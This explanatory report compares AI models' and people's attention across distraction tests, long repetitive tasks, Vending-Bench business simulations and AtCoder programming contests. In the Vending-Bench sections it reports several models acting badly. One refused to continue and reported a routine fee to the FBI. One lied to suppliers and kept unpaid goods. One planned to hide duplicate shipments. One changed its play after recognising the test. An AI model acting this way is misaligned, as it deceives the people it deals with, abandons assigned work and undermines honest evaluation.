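Conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 37 percentage points and people's by five, but the two groups did different tasks. People saw coloured words, and experimenters recorded their reaction times. The models read two pieces of text and had no time limit, which should have helped them. The text version also lacks the competition between reading and seeing that makes the task hard for people. A model only has to keep track of which of two words the question is about. Nobody tested people on the text version, which they might find very easy.

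Large and small models also differed, which the average does not show. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict lowered scores by only about four points more than it did for people, and the margin of error for that difference includes zero. Only three of the nine had a larger drop than people did. Hou and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which might do even better.

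On the flanker task, the average model lost 12.5 points when the symbols conflicted, compared with 5.9 for people. But only 18 of the 54 models did better than chance when all the symbols agreed. A model that can't do the task does equally badly with and without conflict, so including such models lowers the average loss. The 18 models that passed lost about 32 points more than people did. Some of them may have passed by copying the outer symbols, which would exaggerate the gap, but Hou and colleagues found a similar gap when they used separate items to choose the models.

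Large models did better than people on a related test that requires pressing for one colour and holding back for the other. People wrongly pressed 21.4% of the time, while none of the nine large models did. People respond under time pressure and build up a habit of pressing, whereas the models had no time pressure and no physical movement to stop.

### Long lists of coloured words

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can do the Stroop task with real colours. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) showed such models pictures of word lists and asked them to name the colours. According to *AI fails classic attention test*, PNAS Nexus' news release for the published version, GPT-4o got 91% right on lists of five conflicting words, 57% on lists of ten and 15% on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20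 words but fell to 24% at 40. When the lists mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell to nearly zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 had similar trouble.

*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) gives even lower figures for the same study, with GPT-4o at 1% for both 20 and 40 words and Claude at 10% for 40. The exact percentages are uncertain because the two accounts may describe different conditions or scoring methods, but both report a collapse.

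The models were almost perfect when the lists contained strings of the letter X instead of words, so they could evidently identify the colours and keep their place in a list. According to the study's abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, they also did well when the words matched their colours. Conflicting words made them less accurate, and accuracy fell further as the number of these words grew.

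The evidence about people is much weaker. The news release describes them only in general terms, as accurate even on long lists. The original experiment supports this a little, since people got through 100 conflicting words in under two minutes. Showing people the same pictures under a stated time limit would be easy and would provide a proper baseline.

Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the transformer's design. They think a transformer can only give the word less weight, while people can hold on to a rule that suppresses it completely. The results for large models in *CogBattery* are some evidence against this, because those models are also transformers and were hardly more distractible than people. But *CogBattery* tested them on single items in text, where the conflict is probably weaker than in a long list of coloured words.

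Patel told Dolan that the team does not claim language models can't do the task, and that more training would probably let them handle longer lists. He also said that the models tend to solve it perfectly when they write and run code, but he regards this as avoiding the test, as a person does by blurring their eyes so that they can't read the words. That is fair for comparing two kinds of attention, but an agent's tools matter to someone who wants to know whether it will get a job done.

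The wording of the question also matters. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that most models, when asked "What color is the word in this image?", gave the colour that the word named. The researchers left the question ambiguous on purpose, to mirror what people experience. But people taking the Stroop task know that they must name the ink colour, whereas the models may have misunderstood the question rather than been distracted. A second test is more informative because its prompts were clearer. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct did worse when the prompt told it to ignore the written word than when the prompt did not mention the word. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word drew the model's attention to it.

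### An extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

Irrelevant information in real tasks is more often an extra sentence in the text, since few tasks pit a strong habit against an instruction as the Stroop task does. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested how such sentences affect models' answers to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The researchers then added the irrelevant fact that 20 years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica.

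(A reader who works it out will find that the father was 14 when Claire was born. Shi and colleagues checked that their sentences were acceptable English and left the answers unchanged, but a careful solver might still stop to wonder about this one.)

The researchers started with 100 problems that at least one of their methods could solve, then produced 58,052 versions by adding an irrelevant sentence and varying it in three ways. In one problem, the task is to work out how many more tickets Jeanne needs for her fairground rides.

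| What varied | Closer to the problem | Further from it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Someone rides 8 kilometres to the bus station | Someone's shoe size is 8 |
| Person | Jeanne's neighbour | Ada |
| Number | 8 | 1,000 |

The size of the number made little difference. How many words the sentence shared with the problem did matter.

The researchers tested Codex and GPT-3.5, both long outdated. Codex solved 95% of the original problems when its prompt included a worked example. But with every prompting method, each model answered correctly across all kinds of added sentence for at most 18% of the problems it had originally solved.

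This figure sounds worse than it is, because a model that gets even one version of a problem wrong is counted as failing the whole problem. If a problem has 40 versions, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 40 right only 13% of the time. The 18% is good evidence that the models were inconsistent, but it doesn't mean they usually gave wrong answers.

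The models could also often find the right answer when they had more than one try. With 20 attempts per problem, at least one was correct 99.7% of the time. Someone still has to pick out the correct one, but taking the most common answer improved every method. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped too, as did showing it a worked example that contained some. (This is the opposite of what happened with Qwen2-VL, whose prompt named the very thing to ignore.)

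Shi and colleagues cite studies in which irrelevant information made children and even adults worse at solving problems. They gave their own problems only to models, though, so the results can't show whether Codex was more distractible than a schoolchild.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test that controls the distraction more exactly. The researchers generated each arithmetic problem from a diagram of quantities and the calculations that connect them, then added quantities that do not affect the answer. Because they knew which steps were necessary, they could tell whether a model had used an irrelevant quantity or miscalculated. Irrelevant information increased both kinds of error. Training on problems with strong distractions made models more accurate, even on kinds of problem that were not in the training.

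### When more reasoning means more distraction

The best models now do well on the original test. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning models stayed highly accurate on the problems from Shi and colleagues, however long the models reasoned. The problems have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training.

Gema and colleagues wrote new prompts. A typical one starts with the statement that you have an apple and an orange, and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. One to five distractions, such as statements about probability or pieces of computer code, appear in between. The answer is always two.

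With mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every question correctly when it did little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With computer code as the distraction, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was steadier. With code, it was less accurate overall but improved when it reasoned more. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractions.

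The evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy is stronger for Opus 4 than for R1. Gema and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning in two ways. In one, they told the model how much to reason, with instructions such as "think harder" and a token limit. In the other, they let it answer each question five times and compared its short answers with its long ones. The second method can't separate cause from effect, because a model that is already confused may write more. R1's accuracy collapsed only with the second method, while Opus 4 became less accurate with both.

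The models' written reasoning suggests how this happens. It identified the distractions, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractions, apparently to use every piece of information in the prompt. That is sensible for exam questions, which seldom include anything unnecessary. When Gema and colleagues made the prompts resemble famous mathematical paradoxes, o3 became more accurate as they added distractions. The researchers think that the familiar wording had led o3 to treat the problem as hard, and that the extra sentences made the resemblance less obvious.

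Examples can correct such errors. In another task, models predicted grades from data that included misleading features. Longer reasoning made some models rely more on those features, but adding a few solved cases to the prompt largely stopped this.

Gema and colleagues conclude that models and people judge difficulty differently, because the question stays equally easy however many distractions surround it. This is plausible for a question as simple as counting apples and oranges, but they tested only models, and the older studies that Shi and colleagues cite found that extra information misleads people too. A person given ten seconds to read a page of probability puzzles before counting two fruits might also make a mistake.

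*Lost in the Noise* (2026) extends the result to more realistic tasks. The study added misleading passages, chosen to resemble useful ones, to four existing benchmarks. It then generated five answers per question and sorted them by length. Without the passages, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two, one with questions that require several facts and one with a retail customer service job. With the passages, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model. Sorting answers by length can't separate cause from effect, so some answers may have been long because the model was already struggling.

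The misleading passages also made the models write more tokens. Unless a model generated those tokens faster, the passages would slow it down as well as make it less accurate. The Stroop task slows people too, but they keep nearly all of their accuracy.

### Finding one fact in a long document

The amount of irrelevant text can also be a problem. To test this, researchers hide a fact in a long document and ask a question that only this fact can answer, varying the document's length and the fact's position. This is usually called a needle-in-a-haystack test.

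If the hidden sentence is "Tomas left his passport in the piano stool" and the question is "Where did Tomas leave his passport?", the two share three words that probably occur together nowhere else in the document. A model can find the sentence by matching those words, without understanding the text around it, and a word processor's search function would do almost as well. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell what is relevant.

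In a harder version of the test, the question and the sentence needed to answer it share no key words. For example, the document mentions that Tomas has coeliac disease, and the question is which guest can't eat the birthday cake. The model has to connect the disease with gluten, gluten with flour, and flour with cake. The test is harder still if other guests talk about the birthday cake, because matching words then leads to the wrong sentences. *Lost in the Noise* used the same kind of passages, which look useful but don't help answer the question.

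A fair comparison with humans has to state how much time people had and whether they could search the document. At the usual reading speed, a person takes about five hours to read 100,000 tokens and may still miss a single sentence. A person with a search function could answer the passport question in seconds but might have to read much of the document to answer the one about the cake.

Longer documents usually contain more misleading material, so the effects of length and distraction are easy to confuse in these tests. Patel and colleagues separated them by comparing two lists of 40 items. The models had almost no trouble with strings of the letter X but had trouble with conflicting colour words, although both lists were far shorter than the documents models can take in.

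### A contest for better attention tests

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list attention among the abilities for which good tests of AI are scarcest. They want test questions to stay private so that models can't learn the answers in training. On 17 March 2026, Google opened a contest for new tests on Kaggle, its data science competition site, offering $200,000 in prizes. Attention was one of five categories. The two best entries in each category would receive $10,000 each, and the four best entries overall would receive $25,000 each. Entrants had until 16 April, and Google planned to announce the results on 1 June.

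Kaggle's platform let entrants try their tests on a range of leading models. The announcement offered no similar way to try them on people, even though the DeepMind framework requires a human baseline. A month is also a short time to design a test and recruit enough people to take it. An entry without human results could rank models by how easily they get distracted, but placing people in that ranking would require another study.

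## Errors over long repetitive tasks

People lose focus on a long, dull task even when nothing distracts them. Norman Mackworth measured this decline in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. Language models don't get tired or bored, but they too can make more mistakes late in a long task. Some of those mistakes would happen even if accuracy stayed constant, because a longer task offers more chances to go wrong, so an experiment has to test whether the error rate itself rises.

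### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer moved twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these double steps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. The rate then rose only slightly, to 28% in the last half hour.

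Mackworth also found that people who alternated half hours of work and rest stayed about as accurate as they had been at the start. When accuracy had declined, a telephone call asking people to do better restored it for a while.

Psychologists introduced a related test, the continuous performance test, in 1956 to look for signs of brain damage. Clinicians now use versions of it to help assess attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Letters appear one at a time, and the person presses a key at every X or, in a harder version, only when an X follows an A. Missed targets usually count as lapses of attention and wrong presses as impulsiveness.

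Recording both misses and false alarms is useful because people may miss more targets without seeing any worse. When targets are rare, people learn to expect fewer and become more reluctant to respond, so their false alarms and correct detections both fall.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the rest of the decline. Resource theory holds that continuous focus wears down mental resources, which fits the finding that people rate these apparently easy tasks as tiring and stressful. The rival account is that the tasks are too boring, so people start thinking about something else. Mackworth's telephone call supports the boredom account, since a reminder can bring people's attention back to the task but shouldn't replace resources that have run out. Resource theory could still explain the call's effect if people hold some effort in reserve and the call made them use it. The effect of the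 rest breaks fits either account, because a break could restore resources or relieve boredom.

Neither account applies easily to a language model. If the model's accuracy falls during a task, the most likely cause is the earlier work in its context.

### Accumulated errors and real decline

Suppose a worker has a constant 0.1% chance of making a mistake on each step, and a single mistake fails the whole task. The chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If the error rate doubles after step 500, the chance is 0.999^500 × 0.998^500, or 22%. The worker therefore fails most 1,000-step tasks even if its error rate never rises.

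The final success rate can't show which of these happened, because a worker with a constant error rate of 0.15% would also finish 22% of the time. Finding out requires comparing the two halves of the task.

| Error rate per step | First 500 steps without error | Next 500 without error, if the first 500 were | All 1,000 without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 61% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1%, then 0.2% | 61% | 37% | 22% |
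| 0.15% throughout | 47% | 47% | 22% |

The same formula gives the length of task a worker can manage. If accuracy per step is a constant p, the chance of finishing without an error falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy, this chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after about 693.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made similar assumptions in 2023 when he argued that language models were doomed because their errors compound. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula also supports a more optimistic conclusion. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets a model manage tasks ten times as long, even though the improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps.

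Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that AI agents fail at a constant rate on real tasks too. He used results from METR, an organisation that tests agents on software tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute of a task, an agent's success rate has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes, and would reach 99% only on tasks that take less than a minute. Ord found that this curve fitted the results fairly well. He explained the pattern by proposing that a long task consists of many parts, and that failing any one of them makes the whole task fail.

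A good fit doesn't prove that the failure rate is constant, though, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and two hours on the other half would complete 48% of one-hour tasks, 28% of two-hour tasks and 13% of four-hour tasks. A single failure rate that matched the one-hour figure would predict only 23% for two-hour tasks and 5% for four-hour tasks. The agent would appear to become more reliable as it went on, even though its failure rate stayed constant within each task.

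Human time is also an imperfect measure of how many steps an agent needs. A four-hour task may contain four times as many steps as a one-hour task, or it may depend on one idea that takes people a long time to find. Agents can notice and correct mistakes, so one error doesn't always ruin the task. Ord's model is best used as a baseline. If an agent does worse on long tasks than the model predicts, researchers have a reason to check whether its performance declines as it works.

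### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues looked for such a decline with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "chair" is 12 and "bread" is −5, the correct totals after "chair" and then "bread" are 12 and 7.

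The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

To distinguish new mistakes from carried-over ones, the researchers also counted an addition as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even when the previous one was wrong. This accuracy also fell, so the models were getting worse at single additions.

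The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the mistakes it contained. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model learns in training to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of wrong sums may be another wrong sum.

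Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all earlier turns were correct, but they still did worse as the number of earlier errors rose.

Reasoning removed the effect in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. The researchers suggest that training these models with rewards for correct answers may have weakened their tendency to continue a text in the same way. Another possible reason they give is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model handled each new turn more independently.

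Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made a mistake on about one number in 10,000.

Sinha and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, usually get better at a task with practice. But they didn't test any people on their task, and Mackworth's participants got worse over two hours. Practice and fatigue both affect people, and which has the larger effect depends on the task and how long it lasts. Few people could add 2,176 numbers in their heads with an 80% chance of getting the right total, but almost anyone could with a spreadsheet, as could a model allowed to run code.

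The test is therefore most relevant to long work that no simple program can do. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three benchmarks of more realistic agent tasks, such as shopping online. They estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating or building on a mistake. They admit these judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it never knew the right method, in which case a clean history wouldn't help.

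The sharp decline over 15 turns probably no longer applies to the leading models of 2026, nearly all of which can reason. The experiment with invented histories is still worth repeating on these models, because agents now work for thousands of turns, and a result at turn 100 can't rule out a slower decline.

### Drifting to an easier rule

A model can also lose track of the task itself. In the n-back test, which psychologists use to measure working memory, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the one n places earlier. In the sequence K, A, K, the last letter matches under the 2-back rule but not under the 1-back rule.

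An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 did well on 1-back and poorly on 2-back and 3-back, and concluded that its working memory was limited to about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that weaker models were following the wrong rule. They gave eight models 50 sequences of 24 letters for each rule and had them name the earlier letter they were comparing with the current one, which showed which rule a model was using as well as whether its answer was right.

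The models differed in how well they kept to the 2-back rule they were given. Qwen 1.5 14B followed the 1-back rule from the start, even after a worked example. Gemma 2 27B started with the 2-back rule, but about halfway through the 24 letters, its answers began to fit the 1-back rule more often. It named the correct letter 57% of the time on average, a score that could easily be mistaken for a sign of limited memory. Llama 3.1 70B followed the 2-back rule throughout and was right 99% of the time.

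Hu and Lewis then tested whether Gemma's own errors caused the drift. They supplied its first answers using the 1-back rule, and the more they supplied, the more it favoured that rule for the remaining letters. Supplying correct answers had a much weaker effect in the other direction. This fits self-conditioning and also shows that a model can drift towards a particular wrong rule instead of making more mistakes at random.

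A drift within 24 letters is far quicker than anything Mackworth saw, but it is little evidence about current models. In 2024, the largest models in the study hardly drifted on the 2-back task. Llama's accuracy declined slightly during the 3-back task, and it performed worse as n grew. At 10-back, without extra practice examples, it answered correctly 72% of the time. Always answering "different" would have scored 67%, since 16 of the 24 letters never match.

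### "Cognitive fatigue" in small models

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, borrow a human term for the way a model's text can deteriorate as it gets longer. They say that the term is an analogy and doesn't mean that models feel tired. Their Fatigue Index combines three measurements taken after each token:

- how little attention the model pays to the original prompt (40% of the index);
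- how far its uncertainty about the next token is from a range they consider healthy (35%);
- how far its internal state has moved from its state at the end of the prompt (25%).

In 27,405 texts, mostly short answers to factual questions, the index rose with length. It also correlated strongly with repetition, at 0.82 to 0.86.

These results don't show a decline like the one in Mackworth's experiment. The index rose sharply within the first five tokens, too early to reflect the effects of a long task. The attention part also tends to rise in any text, whatever its quality, because the weights add up to 1 and each new token takes a share. Although this part has the greatest weight in the index, on its own it did worse than chance at identifying the most repetitive texts. Uncertainty and repetition also overlap, since a model that keeps repeating a phrase usually assigns the next word a high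 probability.

Marwah and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their main tests used OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. No text was longer than 120 tokens, or about 90 words. A developer who runs a small open model could use the index to detect repetition, but it offers almost no evidence about a leading model that works for hours. Outsiders also couldn't calculate it for most leading models, because it requires access to their internal states.

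### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep a small business going over a much longer period. Each agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find suppliers, order products by email, set prices, collect the cash and tell a second AI system, standing in for an on-site worker, to fill the machine. Each job is easy, but a run involved up to 2,000 messages and about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, so it had to keep notes.

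The human baseline was one person who played for five hours without having seen the task before.

| | Mean final worth | Lowest final worth | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 5 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 5 |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 5 |

The person's game covered only 67 simulated days, while the models' runs were often longer. Based on average run length, the person made roughly $5 a day, o3-mini $4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet $14. Claude's average was clearly better than the person's result, but o3-mini seems to have beaten the person only because it had more days.

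The person's worst result was also better than each model's worst, but the person played only one game, so their worst result is the same as their average. Backlund and Petersson expect people to be more consistent than the models, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however many times they played. People may be more consistent, but results from a few more participants would have been much better evidence.

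Most failures began with the same small mistake. The agent treated goods as delivered on the morning of the date given in a supplier's email, when they were still on their way, so its order to fill the machine failed. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, saw that the daily $2 charge continued, and reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to go on, although it had nearly all its money left. In its worst run, o3-mini started describing its actions in words instead of using its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

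A full memory doesn't seem to explain this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the date sales stopped and the date memory filled up was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did better with a memory of 10,000 tokens than with 60,000.

These comparisons show that the amount of text wasn't the main problem, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of its content. Once an agent has sent a hundred messages about a business that no longer exists, those messages fill its context and make another like them more likely. Self-conditioning would explain why the agents rarely recovered, although nobody tested this by replacing the messages with better ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover after it had stopped working for hundreds of messages.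 It noticed the date on a delivery email and made some sales.

### What the newer results measure

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Agents get better tools for notes and reminders. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added GPT-6 Sol in second place, with $14,428.

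According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no signs of getting worse. This is the best evidence that leading models can now keep going over a very long task. However, steady tool use doesn't rule out a rising rate of mistakes, since a model could keep sending emails while its decisions got worse.

The final balance also depends on much more than sustained attention, including bargaining and sometimes dishonesty. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, but this doesn't show that it lost focus more often.

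Recognising a test can also affect a model's result. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model remembered the *Vending-Bench* paper and suspected that failing suppliers and unhappy customers were part of the test. It placed only small orders and so missed the wholesale discounts.

The human comparison is weaker than it was in 2025. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, reports that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that. The $63,000 figure is an estimate by Andon Labs, and no person earned it in a measured run. Models appear to have gone from beating people to trailing far behind them, even though they have improved, because the first *Vending-Bench* compared them with a beginner and the second compares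 them with a hypothetical expert.

*AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests that other researchers have built around online shops and a supermarket. In its own test, agents run vending machines at several sites. It is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed, so the test also tracks how performance changes over time. This is needed to distinguish real decline from one early mistake that was never corrected.

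### Restarting and checking

If a model gets worse because of what is in its context, a fresh context should help. In the example with 1,000 steps, starting a fresh context at step 500 would bring the error rate back from 0.2% to 0.1% and raise the chance of a faultless run from 22% to 37%. The chance couldn't rise above 37% because the original 0.1% error rate would remain.

Sinha and colleagues tried a milder version of this by letting a model see only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept adding correctly. The method suits a running total because the last total contains everything the model needs. But if that total is wrong, every later total will be wrong too, even if each new addition is correct.

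Most tasks require more history than that. An agent that restarts halfway through a year of trading has to know what it has ordered and whom it has paid. If it reads this in its notes, any errors in the notes remain after the restart. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers, and clearing its context wouldn't remove that rule. The original *Vending-Bench* agents could see only a limited part of their history, but that didn't help because new messages about the supposed disaster kept replacing the old ones.

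Checking each step can lower the error rate. If a check corrects 90% of mistakes, an error rate of 0.1% falls to 0.01%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake rises from 37% to 90%. But a check can also make a correct step wrong. If this happens to 0.05% of correct steps, the chance is only 55%, and at 0.1% it is 33%, which is lower than with no checking. When mistakes are rare, nearly every step is already correct, so a checker has to be extremely reliable about leaving correct steps unchanged.

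Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total before each addition. The Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Taking the most common of several answers helped only a little. It would help even less with a misunderstood rule, since a model that does the 1-back task by mistake will make the same mistake each time.

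Checking against a record outside the model's own text is more promising. An agent that looked at its inventory again in the afternoon would have found the missing delivery, regardless of its earlier messages. This works only where such a record exists and the agent or the harness consults it.

People can restart too, but starting a task again doesn't make them less tired. In Hod's model of a worker who returns to the beginning after every slip, accuracy keeps falling across attempts. Everyone eventually completes the required run of N correct operations if the chance of getting each one right falls slowly enough, but some workers never do if it falls faster than t^(−1/N), where t is the number of operations so far. For a run of five, this limit means the chance halves each time t grows 32-fold. Hod's derivation assumes the chance is already small, so it describes an exhausted worker rather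 than a slightly tired one. Such a worker needs a rest, as Mackworth's participants did, while a model with a fresh context can restart immediately with its original accuracy.

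## Contests and research tasks with equal time for people and AI

In a contest with a fixed time limit, a fast contestant can try more ideas, and one that doesn't tire can keep improving its work until the end. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites 12 of the world's best programmers to its World Tour Finals in Tokyo each year. OpenAI, a sponsor of the event, entered an AI system that lost narrowly in 2025 and won by a wide margin in 2026.

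### Ten hours on one problem

In July 2025, the 12 finalists and OpenAI's model had ten hours to write a program for a single problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. Between 10 and 100 robots stand on a 30-by-30 grid, and each has to reach its own destination. The program may first add walls and sort the robots into groups. It can then move one robot by one cell or a whole group in the same direction, and it should use as few commands as possible. An added wall can hold one robot in place while the rest of its group moves on.

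Each program had two seconds per grid, far too little to find a perfect plan, so contestants spent the day improving imperfect ones. On each of 2,000 test grids, a program received one billion points multiplied by the best result any contestant achieved on that grid and divided by the program's own result. If the best program needed 100 commands and another needed 125, the second received 800 million points.

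The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won with about 1.812 trillion points, 9.5% more than the model, which came second with about 1.655 trillion, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Dębiak scored 90.6% of the possible two trillion points and the model 82.7%. His program therefore needed roughly 10% more commands than the best program on each grid, and the model's needed roughly 21% more. These scores measure the quality of the final programs, not how quickly they were written.

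The model was faster at first. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the model led for most of the ten hours. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* adds that it briefly lost the lead, caught up, and fell behind for good only near the end.

All contestants used identical hardware from AtCoder, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). This made the test of their programs fair, but it is very unlikely to have equalised the computing power available to the contestants, because OpenAI's model was comparable to o3, which runs on servers in data centres.

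### Dębiak's exhaustion

PC Gamer's *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)' says former OpenAI employee* (2025) reports that Dębiak wrote after the contest that he had slept ten hours in three days and was "barely alive". He had taken part in several contests in that time. His account does not establish that he would have won by more if rested, or that people can match a machine's endurance only under severe strain.

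The result supports neither conclusion well. Nobody measured how well Dębiak worked in each hour or how he would have done after a good night's sleep. He overtook the model late in the contest, when he should have been most tired, so fatigue didn't stop him from making progress. The model could not get tired, so it lost its lead for some other reason, perhaps because it had stopped finding ways to improve its solution.

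The contest was also a poor test of sustained attention. Only a contestant's last submission counted, so a person who lost concentration for 20 minutes lost only that time. Mackworth's participants, who watched a clock for rare jumps, could not recover a signal they had missed. Dębiak's win shows that a skilled and motivated person can do excellent work while exhausted, at least for ten hours and on a problem where they can make up for lapses.

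### The 2026 finals

The 2026 optimisation contest lasted two days. The organisers chose a problem they expected to favour people, according to Understanding AI. Contestants placed mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20 by 20 stage to produce 100 different brightness levels, such as 0.214 or 0.731. They could change the parts only 200 times in total, so they could not rebuild the stage for each level and needed a design that could produce many levels with small changes.

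A human contestant was briefly ahead on the second day, but OpenAI's system won easily. 안 reported in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, for the Korean broadcaster SBS, that the system scored close to the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score. That maximum corresponds to 50 tests worth a billion points each. AtCoder used 50 tests for the provisional ranking in 2025, so this score may also be provisional.

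A sevenfold lead in points doesn't mean that the system was seven times as good in general. If AtCoder used the same formula as in 2025, a person whose errors in brightness were seven times as large as the AI's would get a seventh of the points, even if both errors were tiny. A more useful comparison is Dębiak's guess, given to Understanding AI, that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's result, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

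The two days may not have given people and the AI equal working time. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, which gave people a chance to sleep. But the rule covered only submissions, so OpenAI's system could have kept working for those ten hours unless OpenAI paused it.

The algorithm contest took place the next day and lasted seven hours. Its five problems had exact answers, and contestants received points only for programs that were correct and fast enough. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists the problems as worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300, while the runner-up scored 4,300.

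No person solved problem C or E, so the runner-up must have earned his 4,300 points by solving A, B and D. Even if all 12 people had pooled their correct answers, they would have scored no more than he did. This is good evidence that the system did something the people couldn't do in seven hours, rather than just doing the same work sooner.

OpenAI's system wasn't always faster than the human contestants. The Chinese programmer jiangly solved problem A before it did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system took about three hours and several failed attempts to solve D, and nearly six hours and five wrong submissions to solve E. In tests on earlier contests, it had usually solved everything in under an hour. Dębiak said that AI systems used to find an answer quickly or not at all, but that this one kept making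 progress.

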